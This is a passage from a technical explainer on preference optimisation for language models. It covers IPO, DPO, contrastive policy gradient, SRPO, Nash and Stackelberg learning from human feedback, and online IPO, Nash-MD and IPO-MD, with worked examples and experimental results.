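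As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. With weak regularisation, it often peaked after only a quarter of the data. Neither the training loss nor accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate among models of the same size, so a developer could not have used either to find the peak.

The researchers fitted the win rate with a curve previously used for RLHF,

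R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall without singling out this formula.

IPO ended with lower KL divergences than DPO and SLiC at the same nominal setting, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. This is partly due to how the paper writes the losses. At a nominal setting b, its IPO loss has a target of 1/b, while DPO has no finite target on a single preference judgement, so the same setting allows different amounts of movement from the reference model. It is fairer to compare the methods' win rates at the same divergence. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, performance peaked at a similar divergence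 for all the losses.

More recently, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that methods with a reference policy were generally less likely to deteriorate at unsuitable settings, but that the reference policy did not raise their peak quality. Shi and colleagues, working with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, found that a larger likelihood gap between better and worse responses did not necessarily improve the win rate. Since a smaller τ sets a larger target gap, its effect needs to be checked against judged responses.

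Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also tested where the lost probability goes. They trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, first on three example paths and then on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data. The probability of the recorded paths could fall sharply under IPO, even though IPO's target was finite.

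### From verdicts to arbitrary scores

Many datasets record a score for each response as well as which response won. The score may be a reward model's output or the fraction of tests a program passes. **Contrastive policy gradient**, which Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed in 2024, extends the squared loss to such scores.

With the score R(y) as the reward, the optimal policy's margin on a pair is (R(y) − R(y'))/τ, so the corresponding loss is

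average of (h(y, y') − [R(y) − R(y')]/τ)².

IPO's loss on recorded pairs is the special case in which the preferred response always scores half a point more than the rejected one. With general scores, each pair has its own target margin. For example, the target is zero for two programs that fail every test, and 1/τ when one program passes every test and the other fails them all.

The name comes from the gradient. Define a penalised score S(y) = R(y) − τ · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Up to a constant factor, gradient descent then changes the policy in the direction

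[S(y) − S(y')] · [∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y')].

The update makes the response with the higher penalised score more likely relative to the other. If both responses are sampled independently from the current policy, the average update is proportional to the policy gradient of the regularised objective. If they come from a fixed dataset, the loss still has the same optimum, as long as the sampler that produced them can generate every response that the reference policy can.

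*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used contrastive policy gradient because its judge gave discrete ratings instead of pairwise preferences. The paper states that the method converges faster than DPO and IPO. It also notes that the method treats a whole response as one action and needs no critic, the extra model that proximal policy optimisation trains to predict rewards.

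One drawback of this flexibility is that the size of the scores matters, since doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving τ. Another is that scores cannot represent a preference cycle. Using the win rate against a fixed sampler as the score recovers the IPO objective, and the result depends on the choice of opponents, as it does in IPO.

### Training a model to revise its answers

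**Self-improving robust preference optimisation** (SRPO), which Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the dependence on opponents by adding a second policy. The first policy, π, writes a response y, and the second, ρ, revises it into y'. The second policy is trained to produce revisions the judge prefers, while the first is trained to write responses that are hard to improve. A KL penalty discourages each policy from moving away from its reference.

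For a given y, the best reviser is another exponential tilt:

ρ(y'|y) is proportional to π_ref(y'|y) · exp(p(y' ≻ y)/τ).

Let v(y'|y) = log[ρ(y'|y)/π_ref(y'|y)]. The reviser can also repeat y unchanged, and the judge prefers y to itself with probability 1/2. Comparing the two options gives

v(y'|y) − v(y|y) = [p(y' ≻ y) − 1/2]/τ.

A squared loss can fit this equation to recorded pairs. The target is 1/(2τ), as in IPO, if the judge always prefers the revision, and −1/(2τ) if it always prefers the original.

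The equation uses the preference between two particular responses, not an average over opponents. Any sampler that covers the response pairs therefore gives the same optimum, provided there is enough data and the model is flexible enough. The reviser can also represent a preference cycle, because it learns a separate set of scores for each starting response. In the three-voter example, it can favour y₃ when revising y₁, y₁ when revising y₂, and y₂ when revising y₃.

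The best first policy then satisfies

h(y, y') = v(y|y) − v(y'|y').

The method raises the probability of responses that the trained reviser is comparatively likely to leave unchanged. It fits this relation with a second squared loss, so the whole method can be trained offline without alternating between two opponents.

In the 2024 preprint, SRPO's win rate on news summaries was 15 percentage points above DPO's after five rounds of revision. The models had trained on Reddit posts, so the news articles were unfamiliar material. Five revisions require much more computation than one answer, so the result is evidence for the complete procedure rather than for the loss alone.

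In *Lecture 6*, Lambert names Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 as the models that led to DPO's wide adoption in late 2023. Cohere later used two extensions of IPO to train Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters. The model's 2025 technical report describes SRPO as part of offline preference training and contrastive policy gradient as a method for reinforcement learning. Cohere also trained and merged several specialised models, so Command A's overall performance does not show how much either method contributed.

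## The preference game and its equilibrium

Offline IPO maximises the win rate against whichever sampler produced the data, so its result depends on that sampler. Suppose the judge prefers a to b 90% of the time, b to c 60% and c to a 60%, the reference policy is uniform, and τ = 0.1.

Under a uniform sampler, the win rates of a, b and c are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50, and IPO's optimal policy gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the sampler instead draws c 80% of the time and a and b 10% each, the probabilities become 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32, making b the most likely answer. A policy that always answered a would beat this one 66% of the time.

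These preferences could not come from a population of people with consistent rankings. Any ranking of three responses agrees with at most two of the three majorities in the cycle, so the percentages could total at most 200%, but here they total 210%. A trained preference model or people who sometimes contradict themselves could produce them.

The example needs three responses because, as noted earlier, the sampler makes no difference with only two.

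### Two policies competing for win rate

A policy that does well against every opponent would not depend on a sampler. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define such a policy through a game. Two players choose policies π and π', and the judge compares a response from each. The first player's payoff is p(π ≻ π') and the second player's is p(π' ≻ π), which equals 1 − p(π ≻ π'). The first player wants the policy with the best worst case:

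π⋆ = the policy π that maximises the minimum of p(π ≻ π') over all π'.

Because the payoffs always add up to one, von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The highest win rate v that the first player can guarantee therefore equals the lowest that the second player can hold the first to. The two players have the same options, so the second can also guarantee v, which holds the first to 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, so v is one half.

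π⋆ therefore has a win rate of at least 50% against any other policy. If both players choose π⋆, neither can gain by changing policy, so the pair is a **Nash equilibrium**.

In the example, no single response can be the equilibrium because each one loses to another. The equilibrium policy must mix all three so that each has a win rate of exactly one half against it. Writing A, B and C for their probabilities, the conditions are

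0.4B − 0.1C = 0, 0.1C − 0.4A = 0 and 0.1A − 0.1B = 0.

The solution is A = 1/6, B = 1/6 and C = 2/3.

This idea is older than language models. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), Kreweras introduced it as a voting rule and Fishburn developed it systematically under the name "maximal lotteries". Other researchers rediscovered it in work on learning from comparisons, where it is called the von Neumann winner. It is also called the minimax winner.

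### The game with a reference policy

Munos and colleagues add the usual KL penalty, partly because a preference model may be less accurate on responses unlike those it learned from. The first player's payoff in the **regularised preference game** is

V(π, π') = p(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

The game subtracts a penalty from each player's payoff for that player's distance from the reference policy and adds the same amount to the other player's payoff, so the two payoffs still add up to one.

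Suppose the rival's policy π' is fixed. Its KL term is then a constant, and what remains is the IPO objective with π' as the sampler, as Calandriello and colleagues point out. The best reply is therefore the familiar exponential tilt, with probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π')/τ). At equilibrium the policy is a best reply to itself, which gives

**π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z.**

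Because π appears on both sides, this equation is not an explicit solution, unlike the formula for offline IPO. Game theorists call its solution a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often, but not always.

Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one policy satisfies the condition. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves existence with a minimax argument like the one above. Uniqueness has a short proof. Suppose π₁ and π₂ both satisfy the condition. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

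log π₁(y) − log π₂(y) = [p(y ≻ π₁) − p(y ≻ π₂)]/τ + a constant.

Multiply both sides by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and sum over all responses. The left side becomes KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁). On the right the constant drops out, because both policies sum to one, and the rest is

[p(π₁ ≻ π₁) − p(π₁ ≻ π₂) − p(π₂ ≻ π₁) + p(π₂ ≻ π₂)]/τ = (½ − 1 + ½)/τ = 0.

Both divergences must then be zero, so the two policies are the same. Without the KL terms, ties can produce several equilibria. For instance, if the judge is indifferent between all responses, every policy is an equilibrium.

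The table compares three policies for the example. The worst case is the win rate against the most damaging rival.

| Policy | a | b | c | Win rate against uniform | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO, uniform sampler, τ = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Regularised equilibrium, τ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Unregularised equilibrium | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 50% | 50% |

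Offline IPO does best against the opponent it trained on, and a policy that always answers c can exploit it. The unregularised equilibrium cannot lose on average, and here it ties with every policy.

The regularised equilibrium also loses to the rival that always answers c, because the 50% guarantee now applies to V instead of the plain win rate. Rearranging V(π⋆, π') ≥ 1/2 gives

p(π⋆ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 + τ · [KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π' ‖ π_ref)].

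A rival policy can therefore beat the equilibrium policy only if it is further from the reference policy than the equilibrium policy is. The rival that always answers c wins 52.6% of comparisons, but its distance penalty is 0.110, compared with 0.012 for the equilibrium policy, so its total payoff is only 0.43. The same inequality implies that the equilibrium policy beats the reference policy unless the two are identical.

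### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A training algorithm reaches the equilibrium only approximately. The **duality gap** measures how exploitable the current policy still is. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* defines it as

gap(π) = (the maximum of V(π', π) over π') − (the minimum of V(π, π'') over π'').

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, the gap is twice the amount by which a best-responding opponent's payoff exceeds one half. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports this excess instead of the gap, so its figures are half as large for the same policy.

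A policy's gap depends on the game in which it is measured. The offline IPO policy in the table has a gap of 0.115 in the unregularised game and 0.053 in the regularised one. Each equilibrium has a gap of zero in its own game, but the regularised equilibrium has a gap of 0.051 in the unregularised game, and the unregularised equilibrium has a gap of 0.046 in the regularised one. An algorithm that converges in one game has therefore not necessarily converged in the other.

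### Condorcet winners, Smith sets and copies

Most of the arguments for this equilibrium come from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A response that beats every other response in a majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, and a voting rule should arguably choose it. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the unregularised equilibrium always selects the Condorcet winner when one exists.

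Methods based on average win rates lack this property. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five labellers rank y₁ first, y₂ second and y₃ third, while the other three rank y₃ first, y₁ second and y₂ third. The Condorcet winner is y₃, which beats each of the others three votes to two. But y₁ has the highest average rank because everyone places it above y₂. RLHF without a KL penalty would therefore always choose y₁.

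The regularised equilibrium falls between the two. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, it gives y₃ a probability of 0.64 and y₁ 0.31, while offline IPO with a uniform sampler gives them 0.33 and 0.65. At τ = 1, the regularised equilibrium also puts y₁ slightly ahead, 0.37 to 0.36. Strong regularisation keeps the equilibrium policy, and therefore its opponent, close to π_ref, so the result is close to that of offline IPO with π_ref as the sampler. The proofs by Liu and colleagues concern the limit as τ goes to zero, but the Condorcet property can fail well before regularisation becomes extreme.

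When there is no Condorcet winner, the natural generalisation is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. Liu and colleagues prove that, again without ties, the unregularised equilibrium puts probability only on responses in this set, though not necessarily on all of them. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, and the equilibrium assigns probability one third to three of them and zero to the fourth. With KL terms, every response that π_ref can produce has some probability, including responses outside the Smith set.

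Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replaced the payoff p with a function Ψ(p) and asked which functions preserve the Condorcet and Smith properties. The equilibrium still selects the Condorcet winner if Ψ(p) ≥ Ψ(1/2) whenever p > 1/2 and Ψ(p) < Ψ(1/2) whenever p < 1/2. A preference model that gets the sizes of majorities wrong but their directions right would therefore still lead to the Condorcet winner. For the Smith property, Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) must also be constant. Many functions besides the identity satisfy both conditions, so these properties do not single out win rate as the payoff.

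Another argument for the unregularised equilibrium is that duplicating a response does not change the total probability given to each distinct response. Suppose we add a second copy of b to the three responses in the running example, and the sampler draws all four equally often. The win rate of a rises from 0.60 to 0.675 and that of c falls from 0.50 to 0.475, although nobody's preferences have changed. The equilibrium still gives a 1/6 and c 2/3, and the two copies of b share the remaining 1/6. This matters in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. But Halpern and colleagues note that the result holds only for exact copies. Near-copies can change the equilibrium, however similar they are.

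### Randomising over responses

If preferences are cyclic, the equilibrium policy gives different answers to the same prompt. Munos and colleagues think this reflects a divided population better than a single answer would. They describe three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. When the types are equally common, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. If one type becomes slightly rarer, these probabilities shift slightly, whereas a policy trained by RLHF without a KL penalty can switch from always giving one response to always giving another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tested a training method based on the maximal lotteries voting rule, using a cyclic preference among three colours. The trained language model named each colour about 33% of the time.

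Liu and colleagues argue that the equilibrium will usually preserve minority preferences. When there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses. They prove that, for a fixed panel of three or more labellers whose rankings are uniformly random or follow the Luce model, the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of responses grows.

The randomness comes from the small panel, as in their result on cycles. In a large population that follows a Luce model with unequal weights, the response with the largest weight is a Condorcet winner, and the unregularised equilibrium always produces it. The election data described earlier are consistent with this. Whether the equilibrium produces varied answers in practice therefore depends on how the judge represents disagreement.

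Even when the equilibrium mixes responses, their probabilities do not measure how many people rank each one first. Suppose 40% of people rank A above B above C, 30% rank B above C above A, and 30% rank C above A above B. The equilibrium gives A 40%, B 20% and C 40%. C gets twice the probability of B, although 30% of people rank each of them first.

In the running example, a's equilibrium probability falls as a beats b more often. If a beat b only 60% of the time, all three responses would have probability 1/3, but at the actual 90%, a's probability is 1/6. As a's win rate against b rises, an equilibrium policy has to give more weight to c, which beats a.

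Randomisation also has a direct drawback. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) argue in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that it is undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. In the running example, the unregularised equilibrium policy returns b one time in six, although the judge prefers a to b 90% of the time.

### Majorities, minorities and strength of preference

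With only two responses, the equilibrium is the same as IPO's optimum, so without regularisation it always gives the majority's choice. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects that, when opinion is almost evenly split, a tiny change could then switch the policy from always answering y₁ to always answering y₂.

Shi, Liu and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff function of p guarantees a unique equilibrium matching a target such as the proportional policy described earlier. This holds even if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

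Win rate also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose 51% of people slightly prefer y₁, 49% strongly prefer y₂, and everyone votes for the response they prefer. People would be better off on average with y₂, but the votes show only that 51% prefer y₁. No method can recover the strength of those preferences from the votes alone.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much a method can lose in this way. They assume that each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y' with probability σ(k · (u(y) − u(y'))). A larger k means more decisive votes. The **distortion** of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case. For the equilibrium, with unlimited data, it is at most

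(k/2) · (e^k + 1)/(e^k − 1).

This is 1.08 at k = 1 and about 5 at k = 10, so with very decisive voters the equilibrium could provide as little as a fifth of the achievable utility. If each person supplies one comparison, no method has a better worst case. Even without a KL constraint, RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about k when k is large, twice that of the equilibrium. With a constraint, their distortion can grow exponentially in k or have no limit, depending on how the pairs were sampled.

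Offline IPO without regularisation shares the lower bound of about k, because it also chooses the response with the highest win rate against the sampler. The equilibrium keeps its guarantee when the KL terms are added, if it is compared only with policies no further from the reference policy. On this measure, the equilibrium is the best available use of pairwise data, though its worst case can still be poor.

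The guarantee applies to the average over everyone, so a minority may fare much worse. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose giving different groups different policies. Their algorithm uses information about each user, such as account settings, and is designed to find a policy that no fixed alternative beats by much within any named group, even if the groups overlap.

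They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with separate ratings. In the worst-off group, the average distortion was 1.28 for the ordinary equilibrium and 1.08 for the group-based policy. The experiment involved no language model, and the method requires the groups to be known in advance. But the results show that much of the loss to minorities can come from giving everyone the same policy.

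### A game with a first mover

Pásztor and colleagues propose a different solution based on Stackelberg games, in which one player moves before the other. The Leader and the Follower have the same roles as the writer and the reviser in SRPO, but here both policies train on newly generated responses.

With positive KL penalties, the solution is unique. Without them, there is always a solution in which neither player randomises, because the Follower sees the Leader's response before choosing its own, so neither gains from randomising. The Leader chooses the response with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. In the running example, a and c tie, since each loses 60% of the time to its strongest opponent. The Leader is therefore guaranteed a 40% win rate, compared with 50% for the Nash policy, whose opponent cannot see the response before choosing its own.

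In return, the Follower can revise an answer. Suppose preferences form a symmetric cycle and a user wants one particular response. Two independent draws from the Nash policy include it 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. If the Leader responds first and the Follower then revises around the cycle, the chance of including it is 67% after two responses and 100% after three. Much of this advantage comes from avoiding repeats, since a system that drew from the Nash policy and discarded repeated answers would also reach 67% and 100%.

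Pásztor and colleagues first tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using a preference model trained on 11,826 human-annotated dialogues. They compared it with Nash-MD, an algorithm that Munos and colleagues designed to approach the regularised equilibrium. The Leader was about level with the Nash-MD model, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The Follower's revisions beat the Nash-MD model's responses 59.4% of the time and the Leader's responses 60.5% of the time.

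Training a model specifically to revise responses seems to contribute to this gain, which a second attempt alone does not explain. When the researchers asked the Nash-MD model to improve its own answers, the judge preferred the revisions only 49.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% when the trained Follower revised the same answers. The results do not show that the Leader's policy is a better target than the Nash equilibrium.

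A larger experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The table compares the results with those of a DPO model trained from the same starting point. The last column is accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark in which a program can check whether the model followed each instruction.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | IFEval |
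|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

The Follower has a clear advantage only after the adjustment for length. The DPO model has the highest raw win rate and follows checkable instructions better than the Follower, which does worse on them than the starting model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the game, because the DPO model learned from stronger models' responses and feedback, and the Follower needs two generations per answer. Pásztor and colleagues did not train a Nash policy at this scale.

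## Sampling the pairs from the current policy

The regularised equilibrium is a best reply to itself, while offline IPO learns a best reply to the fixed sampler that generated its dataset. Calandriello and colleagues remove this difference with **online IPO**, which draws two independent responses from the current policy at every step. A preference judge gives the probability p that the first response is better, and the method then updates the policy with the squared loss, using p as a probabilistic label.

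The policy's probabilities affect the loss in two ways, through the margin h and through how often each pair is sampled. Online IPO differentiates only through the margin and treats the sampled responses as fixed. Suppose the judge always prefers y₁ to y₂, the reference policy is uniform and τ = 0.1. The stationary policy of online IPO then produces y₁ 99.3% of the time, as in offline IPO. If the gradient also passed through the sampling, the loss would be lowest when the policy produced y₁ about 80% of the time. This is because a pair containing both y₁ and y₂ can have a lower loss than a pair of identical responses, so training would reward the policy for continuing to produce y₂.

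### Why the stationary point is the equilibrium

For any fixed sampler μ that covers the reference policy's responses, the IPO loss has zero gradient only at the tilted policy derived earlier, in which each response's score is its win rate against μ. In online IPO, μ equals π at the moment of each update, so the gradient is zero exactly when

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z,

which is the condition for the regularised equilibrium. Only one policy satisfies it, so online IPO has only one stationary point.

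The support condition, which was a problem offline, now holds automatically because a policy with finite logits gives some probability to everything the reference policy can produce. If the policy drifts towards a bad response that no dataset contains, that response starts to appear in the sampled pairs and the judge marks it down.

Calandriello and colleagues call the equilibrium the minimiser of the online loss. "Stationary point" is more accurate, because every update changes the sampler and therefore the loss. The proof shows where training can stop, but not that training will get there rather than oscillate.

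### The same direction as self-play

A more direct way to look for an equilibrium is **self-play**, in which the policy plays the preference game against a frozen copy of itself and follows the gradient of its own payoff. With u(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], that gradient is

G = average over y from π of ∇log π(y) · [p(y ≻ π) − τ · u(y)].

The average of ∇log π(y) over responses from π is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. Adding a constant inside the square brackets therefore leaves G unchanged.

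In online IPO, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

2 · (h − [p(y ≻ y') − ½]/τ) · [∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y')].

Exchanging y and y' reverses the sign of both factors, so the two gradient terms contribute equally on average, and we can keep only ∇log π(y) and double the result. Averaging over y' then replaces p(y ≻ y') with p(y ≻ π) and u(y') with a constant. This constant and the ½ drop out, leaving −(4/τ) · G.

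Gradient descent on the online IPO loss therefore moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as self-play. Calandriello and colleagues give the factor as 2/τ because they count only one of the two possible verdicts on each pair in their proof. The constant affects only the step size.

Online IPO's gradient estimates are less noisy than those of a plain policy-gradient version of self-play, because it updates the probabilities of both responses in each pair instead of only one. Suppose the policy answers y₁ 90% of the time and y₂ otherwise. When the two sampled responses differ, the self-play estimate of the gradient with respect to the log-odds of y₁ is proportional to 0.1 if y₁ is the response updated and to 0.9 if y₂ is. The online IPO estimate is proportional to 0.5 in both cases.

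The two-sided estimate never has more variance than the one-sided one, because it is the average of two one-sided estimates with the same distribution. Calandriello and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this result. The condition is unnecessary, but when it holds, the variance falls by at least half. This comparison applies when both estimates weight the pair by p − ½ − τh, and it leaves out the extra computation needed to differentiate through a second response.

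### Online DPO settles elsewhere

DPO can also train on fresh pairs, but its stationary points satisfy a different condition. For every response y,

p(y ≻ π) = average of σ(τ · h(y, y')) over y' from π.

For online DPO to be stationary, the Bradley–Terry scores implied by the policy must predict each response's actual win rate against that policy. If the judge's preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the RLHF solution meets this condition regardless of how the pairs are sampled. The regularised equilibrium usually does not. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, with two responses, it does so only when the judge is indifferent. For example, assume the reference is uniform, τ = 1 and the judge prefers y₁ 80% of the time. Online IPO is then stationary when the policy answers y₁ 57% of the time, and online DPO is stationary when it answers y₁ 80% of the time.

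When all the score differences are small, the DPO condition is nearly the equilibrium condition with τ/4 in place of τ, the same factor of four as between the offline losses. In the earlier cyclic example with responses a, b and c, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 had probabilities of 0.39, 0.13 and 0.48. Online DPO at the same τ is stationary at about 0.23, 0.12 and 0.64, which is almost exactly the equilibrium for τ = 0.025.

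### Nash-MD and its mixed opponent

Munos and colleagues had already proposed an algorithm for the same equilibrium. **Nash-MD** is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that limit each step by penalising its divergence from a starting point. It uses a blend of the current and reference policies as both the starting point and the opponent. With learning rate η, the blend is

m(y) = π(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) / Z,

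a **geometric mixture**, which averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities. The new policy is then proportional to m(y) · exp(η · p(y ≻ m)).

If π⋆ is the regularised equilibrium, each step satisfies

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_new) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π⋆ ‖ π) + 2η².

The proof depends on playing against the mixture. Moving from π to m adds at most ητ · [KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref) − KL(m ‖ π_ref)] to the bound. The improvement step from m adds η · [½ − p(π⋆ ≻ m)] and the 2η² term. The two bracketed terms sum to η · [½ − V(π⋆, m)], where V is the payoff in the regularised game. An equilibrium policy has a payoff of at least ½ against any opponent, so this sum is never positive and drops out of the bound.

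Munos and colleagues set η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) at step t, starting from t = 0. After T steps, the divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The reference policy's weight in the mixture is 2/(t + 2), so the opponent starts as the reference policy and gradually approaches the current one. At τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 under this bound takes 80,000 steps, and each step requires the exact win rate of every possible response.

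Nash-MD's convergence guarantee is still useful in practice because it applies to the final policy. Many older methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and storing many copies of a language model takes a lot of space. The known convergence rate for a related method, which plays against the unmixed current policy, also depends on the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy assigns to any response. That probability is tiny for a language model, and the bound for Nash-MD does not depend on it.

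A language model needs an approximate version, **Nash-MD-PG**, where PG stands for policy gradient. It draws y from the current policy and the opponent's response y' from the mixture π^(1−β) · π_ref^β, with β now a separate setting between 0 and 1. The update follows the average of

∇log π(y) · [p(y ≻ y') − ½ − τ · u(y)].

At β = 0 this is self-play, and at β = 1 the opponent is always the reference policy. The convergence theorem does not cover this version, which takes single gradient steps and keeps β fixed.

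In a summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, the policy trained with β = 0.125 won 59.2% of comparisons with the self-play policy and 83.7% with one trained only against the reference. The win rate against self-play was nearly even at β = 0.25, at 50.4%, and was 54.5% at β = 0.375. These results suggest that a little mixing helps, but they do not identify the best amount. The researchers used the same training settings for all these variants instead of tuning each one.

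### IPO-MD

**IPO-MD**, the second algorithm that Calandriello and colleagues introduce, combines the mixture with the squared loss. Both responses come from the mixture m, proportional to π^(1−β) · π_ref^β, and the loss updates π. Substituting m for the sampler in the IPO solution gives the fixed point

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ m)/τ) / Z.

Nash-MD-PG has the same fixed point when β and τ are the same. Raising both sides to the power 1 − β and multiplying by π_ref(y)^β gives an equation for the mixture itself:

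m(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((1 − β) · p(y ≻ m)/τ) / Z'.

The mixture is therefore the regularised equilibrium at strength τ/(1 − β). With β = 0.125 the regularisation is 14% stronger than τ, and with β = 0.5 it is twice as strong.

For β above zero, the trained policy is a best reply to the mixture but generally not an equilibrium. In the example with a, b and c, when τ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the mixture assigns them probabilities of 0.42, 0.19 and 0.40, while the trained policy assigns 0.48, 0.09 and 0.43. The trained policy gives a the highest probability, whereas the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives c the highest. To get an equilibrium policy from IPO-MD, a developer would have to deploy the mixture.

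Sampling from the true mixture is impractical because its normalising constant is a sum over all possible responses. Calandriello and colleagues instead mix the two models one token at a time, as Munos and colleagues did. They run both models on the text so far, average the two log-probabilities of each possible next token with weights 1 − β and β, normalise the result, and sample the next token from it.

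Mixing token by token generates responses from a different distribution than the true mixture. Suppose the current policy and the reference both choose the first token A or B with equal probability. After A, they assign the same probabilities to every continuation. After B, there are two possible continuations, to which one policy assigns 90% and 10% and the other 10% and 90%. With β = 0.5, the true mixture starts with B only 37.5% of the time, because it gives less weight to responses whose probabilities differ between the policies. But token-by-token mixing starts with B half the time, because it chooses the first token without considering how the policies differ later. The result about strength τ/(1 − β) applies to the true mixture, and Munos and colleagues leave the size of the discrepancy to future work.

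In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender model with a version of IPO-MD that replaces the geometric mixture with a moving average of each model's weights.

### A missing term in the IPO-MD gradient

Proposition 5.1 of Calandriello and colleagues gives the expected gradient of IPO-MD, but its proof wrongly assumes that ∇log π(y) averages to zero over responses from the mixture. The average is zero over responses from π, but in general not over responses from the mixture when β is above zero, because the mixture's normalising constant also changes with π. For example, if a policy gives the first of two responses, y₁, 90% of the time, the reference is uniform and β = 0.5, then the mixture gives y₁ 75% of the time. The average gradient of log π(y) with respect to the log-odds of y₁ is then 0.75 · 0.1 − 0.25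 · 0.9 = −0.15.

The correct formula keeps a centring term. If ū is the average of u(y) over responses from m, the expected gradient of the loss is

−(4/τ) · average over y from m of ∇log π(y) · [p(y ≻ m) − ½ − τ · (u(y) − ū)].

The error does not affect the fixed point. At that point τ · u(y) equals p(y ≻ m) plus a constant, and the mixture's average win rate against itself is ½, so the bracket is zero for every response. Without ū, the formula would generally not be zero there. The error does not affect training either, since the code differentiates the loss directly.

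### The summarisation experiment

Calandriello and colleagues compared six online methods on text summarisation. The policy was a 770-million-parameter model, first fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts. A 3-billion-parameter preference model, trained on 92,820 human comparisons of such summaries, judged the policy's summaries during training. Training used news articles from the XSum dataset and ran for up to 30,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, then compared the methods' summaries of other XSum articles.

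The researchers tried five values of τ from 0.1 to 10 and, for the two methods that use a mixture, β = 0.125 and 0.25. They then ran each method at its best setting with three random seeds. For each pair of methods, they compared every run of one with every run of the other on 2,000 prompts. The table gives the average win rate over these nine comparisons, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

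| Opponent | Online IPO wins | IPO-MD wins |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | – | 48.5% (2.4) |
| IPO-MD | 51.5% (2.4) | – |
| Online DPO | 60.8% (3.8) | 60.0% (2.8) |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% (2.5) | 59.4% (2.0) |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% (3.0) | 60.8% (2.6) |
| RL with a reward model | 79.1% (1.2) | 77.8% (0.4) |

Online IPO and IPO-MD did not differ significantly, and both clearly beat the other four methods. Mixing in the reference policy therefore had no measurable benefit at the best settings. In a separate sweep at a lower learning rate, though, a non-zero β usually improved IPO-MD's results.

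The large margin over RL partly reflects how the researchers selected the models. They chose τ for the RL model based on how well that model performed against the starting model after 10,000 steps. For every other method, they then picked the setting and saved version that did best against that RL model.

IPO-MD's win over Nash-MD-PG cannot be attributed to the loss function alone. The two methods would have the same fixed point at equal settings, and both used β = 0.125, but the best value of τ was 1 for IPO-MD and 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG. The value 0.008 is outside the search range the paper lists, so the tuning of Nash-MD-PG is not fully documented.

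Calandriello and colleagues conclude that the two IPO methods are closer to a Nash equilibrium than the others. The experiment does not establish this, because a policy can beat five rivals and still lose to a sixth, and the researchers did not measure a duality gap.

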